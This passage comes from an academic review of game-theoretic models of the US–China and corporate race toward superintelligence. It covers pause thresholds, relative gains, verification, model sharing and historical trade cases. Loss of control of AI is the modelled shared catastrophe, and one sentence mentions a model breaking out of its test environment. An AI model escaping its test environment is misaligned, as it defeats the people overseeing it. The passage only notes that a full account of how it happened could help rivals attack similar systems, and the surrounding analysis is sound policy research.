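Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models companies instead of states and also finds that each one races harder when there are more of them, provided that the total danger at a given speed doesn't depend on their number. In his main scenario, three racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common limit on research would lengthen this to 69 months and reduce the chance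 of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%.

Gan separates two reasons companies go too fast. Each gains by arriving before the others, which he treats as a contest, and each bears only part of the danger it creates. Removing the contest first eliminates over 90% of the difference in catastrophe risk, but its share depends on which reason is removed first. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the difference if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%. If that chance is 25%, the contest accounts for 44%, somewhat less than the other reason. But Gan partly built in a large role for the contest, because he assumed that racing companies devote half of their computing power to research and then set the contest's strength at whatever level would explain this.

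### Two states that can race or pause

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), two states each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − *W* if its rival wins safely. *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 (losing is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes everything). If the winner loses control of its AI, both states get −*C*. (*C* is unrelated to *c*, the cost of force.) In Armstrong's model, a disaster was never worse than the worst possible defeat, which corresponds to a *C* of 0. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* allows *C* to be larger than 1, so a disaster can do a state more harm than winning does it good.

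If both states make the same choice, A wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−*Δ*/*σ*))

where *Δ* is A's lead in capability and *σ* is uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. Equal rivals each have a 50% chance. Racing carries a 15% risk that the winner loses control, while pausing carries none. A state that races against a pausing rival multiplies its odds of winning by exp(0.15/*σ*). If *σ* is 0.1, that is about 4.5, which turns even odds into an 82% chance.

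For equal rivals, this gives the following probabilities.

| Choices | A wins safely | B wins safely | Disaster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both pause | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| A races, B pauses | 69.5% | 18.2% | 12.3% |
| A pauses, B races | 18.2% | 69.5% | 12.3% |
| Both race | 42.5% | 42.5% | 15% |

Suppose *W* is 1 and B pauses. If A also pauses, it expects a payoff of 0.5. If A races, it expects 0.695 − 0.1226*C*. A should therefore pause too if *C* is at least 1.59. If *W* is 0.7, the threshold falls to 0.81, because losing to B isn't as bad.

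For A to pause while B races, *C* must be much higher (8.86 if *W* is 1, or 5.91 if *W* is 0.7). If B pauses, A raises the chance of disaster from 0 to 12.3% by racing. But if B races, A lowers the chance only from 15% to 12.3% by pausing, and gives up more than half of its chance of winning.

Roussel and colleagues distinguish four outcomes. The next table gives the values of *C* that lead to each when *W* is 1, first for equal rivals and then for a leader that would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice.

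| Outcome | What the states do | Equal rivals | Clear leader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.59 | Below 1.35 |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower races | Never | 1.35 to 3.56 |
| Trust | Each pauses if it expects the other to | 1.59 to 8.86 | Never |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.86 | Above 3.56 |

In Subversion, the follower raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing against a leader that is being careful. But a joint pause is easier to be sure of when one side has a clear lead. Equal rivals will pause without trusting each other only if *C* is at least 8.86, while 3.56 is enough with a clear leader, because the leader pauses anyway and the follower then has little to gain from racing.

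The thresholds also depend on *σ* and on the 15% risk. If *σ* is 0.2, the threshold for equal rivals is 0.76 for matching a pause and 2.16 for pausing alone, because cutting corners helps less when nobody knows what it takes to win. Roussel and his co-authors based the 15% on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly bad outcome. In the model, a state that takes more risk also gains more speed. If racing carried a 30% risk, the threshold for matching a pause would fall to 0.58, but the threshold for pausing alone would rise to about 21.

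They argue that a joint pause is becoming more likely because governments and the public increasingly worry about losing control of AI. Their evidence includes a 2023 open letter with over 30,000 signatures, American opinion polls, and the AI safety institutes that several governments have founded. Most of this evidence shows that more people think a disaster could happen, whereas *C* measures how bad it would be compared with the benefit of winning. Much of the evidence also comes from the United States and Britain, and a joint pause would need China's participation.

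### Adding a concern for position

The states in this model care only about their own payoffs. We can give them a relative-gains weight, *r*, by subtracting *r* times the rival's payoff from each state's own, as in Snidal's two-state formula.

A safe win is then worth 1 − *r*(1 − *W*) and a safe loss is worth (1 − *W*) − *r*. The difference between them is *W*(1 + *r*), up from *W*. Each state loses *C* in a disaster but values its rival's loss at *rC*, so its net loss is only (1 − *r*)*C*. A concern for position therefore makes winning more attractive and disaster less frightening.

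The table gives the thresholds for equal rivals with *W* at 1, *σ* at 0.1 and a 15% risk from racing.

| *r* | Difference between winning and losing | Weight on a shared disaster | *C* needed to match a pause | *C* needed to pause alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | *C* | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.8*C* | 2.63 | 13.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5*C* | 5.77 | 27.6 |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.2*C* | 18.3 | 83.8 |
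| 1 | 2 | 0 | Never | Never |

In the last row, a state cares only about relative gains, so a disaster that hurts both sides equally has no effect on its decision. If its rival were racing at the usual 15% risk, the state would race too, even if its own victory were sure to end in disaster, because it would rather be level with its rival after a disaster than behind after a defeat.

Adding *r* can count the same fear twice, because Roussel and colleagues already include hostility and military advantage in *W*. If *W* is high because the loser expects the winner to bully it, adding an *r* for the same reason would exaggerate the incentive to race, just as a separate penalty for the gap would in Powell's model. The table applies only to states that mind being behind even apart from what the winner might do to them.

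### When a shared disaster drops out of the decision

Powell's states have an *r* of 0, so a disaster counts in full for them, but they may still ignore it for a different reason. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies a race already under way, in which each state must choose between deploying AGI first and letting its rival do so.

Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the leader and nothing to the follower, deploying it costs 10, and there is a 20% chance that it causes a disaster costing each state 1,000. The leader expects 80 − 200 − 10 = −130. The follower expects −200, because it faces the same risk of disaster but gains nothing from AGI. Leading is therefore better by 70. If the disaster cost 10,000, the leader would expect −1,930 and the follower −2,000, which is still a difference of 70. The size of the disaster doesn't affect the difference because a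 state bears the same expected loss from it whether it leads or follows.

Both states would be better off if neither deployed, since each would get 0 instead of −130 or −200. Tan calls this situation the "suicide region". It gets larger as the disaster gets worse, because a worse disaster raises the value AGI would need to have to justify the risk but doesn't make the states less willing to deploy.

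Under nuclear deterrence, a state that does not strike first can expect to survive, so the worse a nuclear war would be, the more reason it has to hold back. But a state that waits in Tan's race gains no safety, because it is still exposed to its rival's mistakes.

The key factor for a state with absolute preferences is how much its own choice changes the chance of disaster. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, A lowers the chance by 2.7 percentage points if it pauses while B races, so A will pause if *C* is large enough. In Tan's model, A can't lower the chance at all, so it won't pause however large *C* is. But if B would also wait, A's restraint would remove the danger completely and *C* would matter again. Tan acknowledges this when he discusses monitoring, noting that a leader that can confirm its rival is far from deploying AGI has time to be careful.

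The disaster also stops cancelling out if a state thinks its own AI would be safer than its rival's. Suppose a disaster means a loss of 1,000, and a state puts its own chance of failure ten percentage points below its rival's. Deploying first is then worth an extra 100 to that state, and the worse the disaster, the stronger its reason to race. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". If each side believes it is the more careful one, both have this reason to race, and at least one of them is wrong.

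### Would a state ignore its own destruction?

An *r* of 1 is implausible when the disaster is human extinction. Realists think that states mind a rival's gains because those gains could threaten their survival. Katzke and Futerman quote Nathan Sears, who pointed out that no state can outlive humanity, so a threat to humanity also threatens every state. A state that minds a rival's gains because it wants to survive would therefore want to avoid extinction, even if its rival would be destroyed too.

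Grieco's formula doesn't allow an *r* of 1 either, since *r* is *k*/(1 + *k*), which stays below 1 for any finite *k*. But a fairly large *k* still leads to strange choices. When *W* is 1, a state would prefer a shared disaster to a safe victory for its rival if *C* is below *k*. With *k* at 4, it would prefer the disaster if that was less than four times as bad as winning is good. A government that hated its rival this much might exist, but it would not be a defensive positionalist trying to stay safe.

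Powell's assumption is therefore more plausible when the disaster is extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The states in his model fear extinction more than a rival's victory if extinction would be worse for them.

Such states might still take large risks. Rendall and colleagues think that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Even an official who didn't care about relative position for its own sake could accept that risk, either because they considered subjugation nearly as bad as extinction or because they believed the rival would race anyway. Officials also have to think about their careers and elections, so a disaster in fifteen years may worry them less than looking weak this year.

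The case for an *r* of 0 is weaker when states would survive the disaster. Suppose a badly controlled AI damaged banks and power grids around the world, and A lost 20 while B lost 50. A would end up 30 ahead. If A's *r* were above 0.4, it would count the accident as a gain. Powell's states might also see some benefit if a weakened B could no longer threaten them. A government with sturdier infrastructure than its rival could have mixed feelings about preventing such accidents, though it would have to be very confident that its rival would suffer more.

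### What happens to the loser

Several other models differ on whether states can avoid a race, partly because they use different assumptions about the loser.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, assume that the loser still benefits. Exactly one state builds AGI, and the other gets a smaller but positive payoff from adopting it later. If either state accelerates, both pay a cost, *c*, for the added risk. Let *x* be the chance that a careful state still wins against one that accelerates. The states are in a Prisoner's Dilemma if

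(0.5 − *x*) × (winner's payoff − loser's payoff) > *c*

and in an assurance game if *c* is larger, because each then prefers to be careful if the other is.

Suppose *x* is 0.2, the winner gets 100 and the shared cost is 20. If the loser gets 60, the left side is 12, which is less than the shared cost, so cooperation is stable. If the loser gets 20, the left side is 24 and the states are back in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the winner subjugates the loser, whose payoff is −100, the left side is 60. The conclusion depends heavily on how far the loser's payoff falls below the winner's, but not on whether the loser's payoff is positive or negative.

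A concern for position would multiply the left side of the condition by 1 + *r* and the right side by 1 − *r*, as described above. With the loser at 60 and *c* at 20, the assurance game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma once *r* exceeds 0.25.

If one state accelerates in this model, the other should too, however large *c* is, because both will suffer *c* anyway. This is the same cancellation that Tan found. He says that his model covers states already in a race, while the model by Abraham and colleagues covers states that can still choose whether to have one.

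In another version of the model, AGI may take many rounds to arrive, and the states earn something from AI in the meantime. Cooperation can then last if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and both states would earn more from careful development than from a race. Careful development might earn more if rushed products caused expensive accidents. As AGI gets closer, these earnings matter less and the states are back in the one-round game.

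Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also published by RAND, is more pessimistic. In his first game, the United States and China would get the most economic growth by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. Each must therefore gain something by holding its rival back, and that gain plays the same role as *W*. Cooperation gets harder when Root adds "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs, which would make losing worse. Repeated play and the option of a pre-emptive strike make it harder still, though Axelrod found the opposite effect for repeated play. Root finds that conditions for cooperation could arise when he includes risks that accumulate for both sides, such as misuse and loss of control, which make the shared disaster worse without improving the outcome for the loser.

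Katzke and Futerman assume the worst for the loser. In their view, a state that cares about survival rates being at a rival's mercy as badly as losing control of AI. They nevertheless conclude that the states face a trust dilemma, which is another name for an assurance game. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table, read in the usual order, swaps the 2 and the 0, but their text describes this version.)

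With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too. The paper therefore argues that inspections could be far from perfect and still work. This result depends mainly on the lone winner's payoff of 2. The paper sets it that low because, in its view, a race would bring a serious risk of war, loss of control, or a seizure of power at home by whoever runs the AI. If a lone winner got 12, the game would be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

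The loser's payoff greatly affects how much trust the states need, though not whether the game is a trust dilemma. If the loser got −50 instead of 0 and the other payoffs stayed the same, a state would have to be 86% sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. Concern for position also raises the required confidence, from 11% to 33% when *r* is 0.5. When *r* is above 0.8, the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma.

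Another of their examples shows how the assumption about the loser can favour racing. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If a Chinese victory is as bad as losing control, the United States should build, because 10% is less than 20%. But suppose a Chinese project would also have a 10% chance of losing control, and a safe Chinese victory would be only 40% as bad as losing control. The expected loss from not building is then equivalent to a 9.2% chance of losing control, which is less than the 10% risk from building, so the United States should hold back.

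*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also treats defeat and catastrophe as equally bad but calls this assumption unrealistic, because states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. It adds that a better payoff for the loser could make racing more tempting. By contrast, Armstrong and colleagues found that lower enmity makes a race safer.

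In the models by Armstrong and Roussel, somebody still wins even if both sides take full care, so a better outcome for the loser only makes winning less important. An agreement might instead prevent anyone from building superintelligence. Suppose two equally matched states would each get 0.6 under such an agreement, and a race has a 15% chance of a disaster that leaves both with 0. If the winner of a safe race gets 1 and the loser gets 0, each state expects 0.425 from racing and prefers the agreement. If the loser gets 0.5, each expects about 0.64 and prefers to race. A milder defeat therefore helps states agree to go slowly, but it can make them less willing to accept a ban.

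Restraint can also become more attractive when a rival's progress hurts a company more. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies choose how fast to advance, and each one's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's. Both risk a shared disaster if the leader advances beyond what safety research can handle. Suppose a year of full-speed progress raises a company's profit by about 10%, a year of full-speed progress by its rival lowers that profit by 2%, and safety research advances at half of full speed. Both companies then prefer pacing themselves to racing if the effective risk of disaster is at least 4% a year. If the rival's progress instead lowers profit by 8%, a risk of 1% is enough, because the companies gain very little when both race.

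Rivals that prefer joint restraint may still be unable to keep to it. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is stable when the risk is low, only pacing is stable when it is high, and either can be stable in between. Pacing gets harder if a company can hide its progress for a while, since it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

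States may overestimate *W*. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that the winner might not gain a decisive advantage over the losers, so winning could be worth less than advocates of racing suppose. States could lower *W* by agreeing to share the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies this idea to Armstrong's model, and Tan calculates how much sharing his own model requires. In the example where a disaster costs each state 1,000, the follower would have to receive about 49% of the value of a safe AGI for the states to stop deploying too early.

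Sharing on that scale would face the commitment problem, because a winner with a decisive advantage could stop sharing. If the advantage were small enough for the loser to enforce the promise, *W* would be fairly low even without sharing.

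## Which AI agreements do relative gains threaten?

The race models treat restraint as a single choice between racing and holding back, but governments could make many kinds of agreement about AI. A hotline between two capitals would make neither much stronger, while a deal on computing power might decide who leads for years. Under the combined condition, a state has reason to refuse an agreement if the agreement creates a large gap, the favoured state can convert that gap into power, and the power is worth more than the cost of force. The table applies this condition to the United States as leader and China as follower.

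| Agreement | Who probably gains more | Can the gap become power? | What the models predict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hotline and incident reports | Neither | Hardly | Both accept |
| Rules against misuse by non-state groups | The United States, slightly | Hardly | Both accept |
| Shared safety research | China | Partly | Both usually accept |
| Chip and model sales | The United States in money, China in capability | Yes | The United States accepts only some sales |
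| Sharing frontier models | China | Yes | The United States refuses if it is confident of its lead |
| Joint limit or pause | Depends on the terms | Yes | Depends on the terms and on verification |

### Hotlines, misuse and safety research

Suppose a hotline lowers the chance of an accidental clash by one percentage point, and each state would lose 1,000 in the clash. Each gains 10, so there is no gap and both should accept at any *k*. Even if China gained 12, the United States should refuse only if its *k* were above 5.

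The two governments have already agreed to something like this. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), they decided during Xi Jinping's state visit in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. In November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had begun. This fits the prediction but is weak evidence about harder agreements, because Fearon expects states to sign vague deals even when they doubt they could enforce serious ones, either for political reasons or as a framework for later talks.

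Incident reports that were too detailed could create a small gap. An account of exactly how a model broke out of its test environment might help a rival attack similar systems, so a government would probably describe the danger without revealing the design.

Both states would also lose if a terrorist group used AI to make a new pathogen. *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) points out that as the two countries advance the technology, others can copy their systems more easily. A rule against publishing the weights of dangerous models would reduce this risk, but China would give up more, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. If each state gained 20 in safety and China lost 10 in influence abroad, China should still accept unless its *k* were above 1.

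Safety research is harder to separate from capability. A method that makes AI follow instructions more reliably prevents accidents, but it also makes the AI a better product and possibly a better weapon. Suppose an American method is worth 20 to each state in avoided disasters and another 15 to China because it improves Chinese models. With a stake of 100, a conversion rate of 0.01 and a cost of force of 5, the United States would later concede 10, which is less than the 20 it gains, so it should share the method. If the improvement were worth 30 to China, the concession would be 25 and the United States should not share the method. It could still share tests and warnings, which do less to improve a rival's models.

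### Selling chips or selling access

When an American company sells chips to China, the United States gets money and China gets computing power. If the United States gains 25 and China gains 60, the United States would later concede 30 on the same assumptions. That is more than it gains from the sale, so it should refuse.

The United States might do better to sell access to a model that runs in American data centres. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) mentions this as a way to compensate a rival without teaching it how the technology works. If the conversion rate fell to 0.004, the concession would fall to 9 and the United States should sign. The seller can also cut off access later, which it can't do with chips it has already delivered. But the buyer might not want to depend on a service its rival controls, and it could use the model's answers to train a model of its own.

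### The terms of a pause

Even if both states would rather pause than race, they have to agree on what to pause. In an earlier example with invented numbers, American models were 8 points ahead on a capability index, China's own efforts added 6 points a year, and copying closed the gap at a rate of 100% a year. If both countries stopped training new models, the United States would stay 8 points ahead, but if they instead capped models at the current American level, China would catch up in about ten months.

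China may resent a pause because it freezes the gap between the two states, while the United States may fear the ceiling it puts on AI capabilities. The strength of each state's objection depends on what it expects to happen without a pause. Suppose a pause is worth 20 to each state because it lowers the risk of a disaster, and each point of American lead adds 3 to the United States' payoff and subtracts 3 from China's.

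| American lead expected without a pause | Pause freezes the lead at 8 | Pause lets China draw level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | US 44, China −4 | US 20, China 20 |
| 8 | US 20, China 20 | US −4, China 44 |
| 16 | US −4, China 44 | US −28, China 68 |

A freeze can favour the country that is behind. If AI is about to take over AI research and widen the American lead, a freeze protects China, so the United States should be the one to refuse.

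The two governments may also disagree about how the US lead would change without a freeze. If the United States expects its lead to grow to 16 points and China expects to catch up completely, both should reject the freeze. No other lead would satisfy both, because the United States would insist on at least 9.3 points and China would accept at most 6.7. If both valued the freeze's safety benefit at 30, they would accept any lead between 6 and 10 points. Greater fear of a shared disaster can therefore make agreement possible, provided both governments feel it.

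A similar dispute arose over the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which let five states keep nuclear weapons and barred the other signatories from getting them. As Stafford and Trager recount, many of the others objected to a permanent division between haves and have-nots. The final text gave them a right to civilian nuclear technology and committed the nuclear powers to disarm eventually. China might also ask for something in return for accepting a freeze that preserves an American lead.

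The United States also has to consider its position after the pause. Brundage and Werner doubt that it could build power supplies as fast as China, so if the pause stopped training but not construction, China might come out of it better prepared to race. A pause that also stopped construction would preserve the American advantage in chips, which China might find harder to accept than an American lead in models.

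A pause would also require both sides to give up potential benefits of AI. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) calls AI disarmament a "nonstarter" for this reason. A government that builds fewer missiles can spend the money on houses or hospitals, but one that gives up frontier AI also gives up the medicines and economic growth it might have brought. This is a stronger argument against a general halt than against a limit on the most dangerous training runs.

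### What verification changes

Suppose both states expect the lead to stay at 8 without a pause, so that a freeze is worth 20 to each if both comply. If the United States secretly kept training for a year at 14 points a year, China would end up 22 worse off than with no pause. If China secretly kept training for a year, it would slightly overtake the United States, which would end up about 7 worse off than with no pause. Fear of either violation could prevent the deal.

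If inspectors caught any cheating within two months, the cheater would gain only about 2 points, and the pause would still be worth about 13 to the other side. Both states could accept the pause, even if each expected the other to cheat, as long as detection took no more than about five and a half months. These figures keep the safety benefit at 20, though cheating would reduce it. Inspections reassure China that a frozen lead won't grow, and reassure the United States that China will stop where it promised to. They don't change the figures in the previous table, which are for the case where both states comply.

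Inspections can also create a gap. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military AI look almost the same, so inspectors would need access to code and training data, which could expose commercial secrets and military weaknesses. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, could visit a power plant without learning much about the country's army. The leader in AI probably has more secrets to lose, so it may refuse inspections that the follower would welcome.

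Counting chips would reveal less than reading code, and Brundage and Werner expect verification to rely on tracking computing power. In an earlier article, *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), Goldstein and Salib say that inspectors need to watch only the very best models, which probably require large, conspicuous facilities. But inspectors would also have to rule out secret data centres, and Patell and Guest think doing so could require fairly invasive tracking.

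Fearon recounts that the Soviet Union rejected on-site inspections in the 1950s because it expected the United States to use them for spying. In 1963 the two sides banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which each could detect from outside the other's territory. Reconnaissance satellites later let them bargain over missiles. The main obstacle in those talks was deciding which missiles to count and how many each side could keep, rather than cheating. Better verification of AI might likewise leave the two governments arguing about the size of the lead.

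### Why lasting terms are harder to settle

Fearon's model explains why such arguments can drag on. There are two possible deals, and each state holds out for the one it prefers in the hope that the other will give in. Let *g* be how much more a state gets each year from its preferred deal, *l* what each state loses each year without a deal, compared with accepting the worse one, and *i* the rate at which both discount the future. In the version with the longest delays, the average time to agreement is

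*g* / (2*il*)

If *g* is 1, *l* is 5 and *i* is 10% a year, the states take a year on average to agree, with about a 63% chance of agreeing within the first year. If *i* is 5%, so that both states care more about the future, the average doubles to two years.

A pause that settles who leads in AI could have a much larger *g*. If *g* were 5, the average delay at a 10% discount rate would be five years, and by then there might be little left to pause. The model probably overestimates the delay because it allows only two deals, and states that can offer compromises may agree sooner.

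A shorter pause would give the two governments less to fight over. If they agreed to stop for a year and then renegotiate, neither would have to accept its position for good. But a short deal is easier to break, because a cheater has less future cooperation to lose. Rapid progress in AI may have the same two effects, because governments have less reason to hold out over terms that will soon be out of date, or to comply with them.

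A state that holds out for a better deal can easily look as though it fears relative gains. In 1955 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, argued against giving up the American advantage in arms production for little in return, because the Soviet economy couldn't keep up indefinitely. Fearon reads this as waiting for a better bargain. An American government that expected China to run short of chips might refuse a pause for the same reason, even if it didn't fear what China would do with its gains.

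### Compensation and its limits

Fearon argues that relative gains can block a deal only if the states can't divide the benefits in a way that preserves their bargaining power. In the pause table, letting China draw level when the lead would otherwise stay at 8 gives the United States −4 and China 44. If China could transfer 10 to the United States, both would gain. It might do this through balanced concessions, such as accepting stricter inspections or opening a market to American companies.

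Fair transfers are hard to calculate in AI agreements because nobody knows what a shared model or a frozen lead will be worth in five years. Fearon notes that states might reject every possible division if they were very averse to risk and unsure about their future gains. Letting states adjust the transfers as they learn more would help, but they could then dispute the adjustments every year.

Cash has another weakness. Stafford and Trager examine it in a model of two states racing towards transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race. Suppose the leader pays the laggard to stop its research. The leader keeps advancing, so it eventually gets so far ahead that it no longer needs to pay. The laggard can foresee this and may prefer to race while it still has a chance. If the leader pays everything at the start, the laggard can take the money and race anyway.

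Stafford and Trager therefore consider a deal in which the laggard does no research and the leader shares knowledge in return. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one. The gap stays the same, so the laggard can still threaten to rejoin the race if the leader stops sharing. Both also avoid the accidents that the laggard's research might have caused.

Whether a deal works can depend heavily on how far ahead the leader is. In one of the model's examples, it works only if the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the lead is one, the laggard would rather try to overtake, and if it is three or more, the leader is confident enough of winning that it won't share. But if losing the race were only a quarter as bad, the deal would fail whatever the size of the lead, because the leader would have less to fear from a race. Higher stakes can therefore make cooperation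 easier in this model, though they make it harder in most race models.

The deal can sometimes survive without good monitoring. The laggard may comply even if the leader can't see whether it is doing secret research, when the breakthrough is far off or accidents would be damaging. If the laggard can't see the leader's discoveries, the leader can hand something over on a fixed schedule.

The main difficulty is that the laggard has to let the leader win. In the example, if only the leader does research, the breakthrough is 25 rounds away on average, so the laggard can expect many rounds of shared knowledge first. China would have much less reason to accept such an agreement if it thought the breakthrough was two years away and the winner might threaten its survival.

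### Sharing the models themselves

Goldstein and Salib want the United States and China to reach transformative AI at the same time. A model is software, so the leader can give the follower a copy at almost no cost, and the follower can catch up at once. But the leader gives up its lead by sharing, so it should share only if it gets something in return, such as a lower risk of losing the race or of provoking a war.

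They illustrate this with a footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is killed. A runner half a mile from the finish, with a rival nine and a half miles behind, may want to continue, but two runners at the starting line should agree to call it off. Suppose that winning the AI race is worth 100 to a state, losing is worth -300, and sharing is worth 0. A state should then race only if it has more than a 75% chance of winning. The argument for calling off the race is therefore strong between equals but weaker for a government that believes it has a safe lead.

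The leader could also keep its best model secret and share a worse one. To address this, Goldstein and Salib propose a joint laboratory that would combine leading American and Chinese companies and receive both governments' AI investment. If the laboratory remained the best in the world, neither country would need to fear a better model elsewhere. Each country would adapt the joint model to its own political system, and the two would split the computing power for running it about equally.

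The last condition may be the hardest for the United States to accept. If it had 100 units of computing power for running AI and China had 20, an equal split would give each 60, so the United States would give up 40 units as well as its lead in models. Without such a split, China would have the best model but would run far fewer copies of it than the United States.

Sharing can also spread dangerous capabilities. Suppose joint development is worth 15 to each state but makes it two percentage points more likely that a terrorist group steals a model and does 1,000 worth of damage to each. Each state would then expect a net loss of 5 and should refuse even if *k* were 0. Sharing with a rival adds another danger. Karl Mueller warns in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that technology that makes a rival less suspicious may also make it better able to attack.

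The evidence from nuclear weapons is mixed. Stafford and Trager argue that only nine states have nuclear weapons, though about 40 could build them, partly because states received civilian technology in return for restraint. But they also cite studies that found states were more likely to seek weapons if they had received civilian nuclear help. One of those studies found that joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty made a state less likely to start a weapons programme, which suggests that the help is safer when it comes with enforceable conditions.

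For AI, the leader could share older discoveries, or give access to its models without sharing their weights. Stafford and Trager assume that a discovery the leader has already tested won't cause new accidents, but testing doesn't prevent deliberate misuse. Defensive help is safer. For example, Brundage and Werner suggest that the United States could repair security flaws in widely used open-source software, which would protect everyone.

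### Making a lead less threatening

If the states can't close a gap, they may still be able to make it harder to use. Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel", a group of leading states and companies that would keep military AI visibly different from civilian AI. Members might have to mark military systems with digital watermarks, run them on separate hardware or keep them on isolated networks. As a precedent, they cite the Cold War, when the superpowers put long-range missiles in underground silos but left space rockets above ground, making the two easy to tell apart.

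In the 25/60 deal, A concedes 30 if B puts its whole lead to military use and nothing if B keeps it civilian. If A thinks there is a 90% chance of military use, it expects to concede 27 and should refuse. If clear markings reduced that chance to 50%, A would expect to concede 15 and should sign. But the markings would show only how B uses its AI today. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to let armed forces convert civilian systems in hours rather than months, so A might get very little warning.

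Patell and Guest consider whether the United States could convince rivals that it wouldn't use a decisive advantage to threaten their survival. Making large sacrifices in advance to show good intentions doesn't help much, because an aggressive state would make them too if that kept its rivals from attacking before it was ready. Promises are also unreliable because the penalties for breaking them may seem trivial once the state is more powerful, and a future government may want different things.

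A more promising option is for the United States to put assets in escrow, which it would lose if it broke its promise. In an earlier example, B promised to demand only 20 but could get 30 once it had its lead. If B would forfeit more than 10 by breaking the promise, A could believe the promise and sign. With a decisive lead, however, B could demand 490, so it would have to put nearly all of the 500 it owned in escrow. Someone would also have to hold those assets where B couldn't seize them.

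Developers could also build AI systems that refuse to help violate another country's sovereignty. But they can't yet make models refuse reliably, and a rival would find it hard to check that no system without this restriction existed. Even a model that refused to design weapons might make scientific discoveries that people could use to build them. Patell and Guest still think that several partial measures together might be enough, since a rival that already doubts a decisive advantage is possible needs less reassurance. The measures would also only have to last until the rival caught up or found another way to protect itself.

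## Have states acted on relative gains?

Compensation and reassurance are worthwhile only if governments turn down deals that would benefit them because a rival would gain more. Political scientists have looked for such refusals in trade statistics, case studies and experiments. The results are hard to interpret, since a state may also refuse a deal because it fears cheating, wants to protect a domestic company or doubts that it would gain, and governments seldom give their full reasons.

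### Quarrels between allies

Grieco tested his model on the Tokyo Round, a set of trade talks that ended in 1979 with codes against non-tariff barriers, such as purchasing rules that favour domestic firms. In *Cooperation among Nations* (1990), he compared how the United States and the European Community carried out the codes in the 1980s. Some, such as the one on customs valuation, worked fairly well, while others, such as those on government purchasing and technical standards, ran into trouble. The same parties had signed all the codes under the same institution and expected to keep trading for decades, so the factors that institutionalists stressed couldn't easily explain the difference. Grieco argued that the Community held back where it expected the Americans to gain more.

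The number of states and the cost of force were the same for every code, so comparing the codes can test only the third quantity, how readily gains convert into power. The result fits Powell's model poorly, because nobody expected the United States and Western Europe to fight, and without that prospect a gap in telephone contracts shouldn't have mattered. It could have mattered through bargaining power, as Grieco argued against Powell. But a European government that kept American firms out of telephone contracts was also protecting its own equipment makers, who would have lobbied for this anyway. The industries in which a country would fall behind are usually the ones whose firms have the most to lose, so concern about relative gains and pressure from domestic firms predict nearly the same behaviour.

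Michael Mastanduno's *Do Relative Gains Matter?* (1991) examined three decisions the United States made about Japan in the late 1980s, when many Americans feared Japan would overtake them in technology.

- **Aircraft.** Japan planned to develop a fighter, the FSX, from the American F-16. Washington had already agreed to help, but in 1989 it reopened the deal to hold back some technology and secure more of the work.
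- **Satellites.** Washington used the threat of trade sanctions to make Japan open its government's satellite purchases to foreign companies.
- **Television.** Some officials worried about Japan's lead in high-definition television, but the White House refused to subsidise an American industry to close it.

Mastanduno found that relative gains shaped policy in the first two cases much more than in the third. The comparison also looks like a test of conversion, because a fighter adds to military power more directly than a television does. But he gave a lot of weight to domestic politics, because officials who believed in free markets were willing to toughen a deal or open a foreign market, but not to run an industrial policy. The satellite case is also ambiguous, since American companies stood to make money from the Japanese market whether or not Japan fell behind.

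In *Power Politics and International Trade* (1993), Joanne Gowa and Edward Mansfield tested more directly whether the number of states matters, using 80 years of data on trade between major powers, starting in 1905. They reasoned that trade frees resources for arms, so a state should prefer to trade with its allies. Allies did trade much more with each other, and the effect was stronger when two great powers dominated the world than when there were several. That fits the version of Snidal's formula that depends on the share of a state's concern that falls on one rival.

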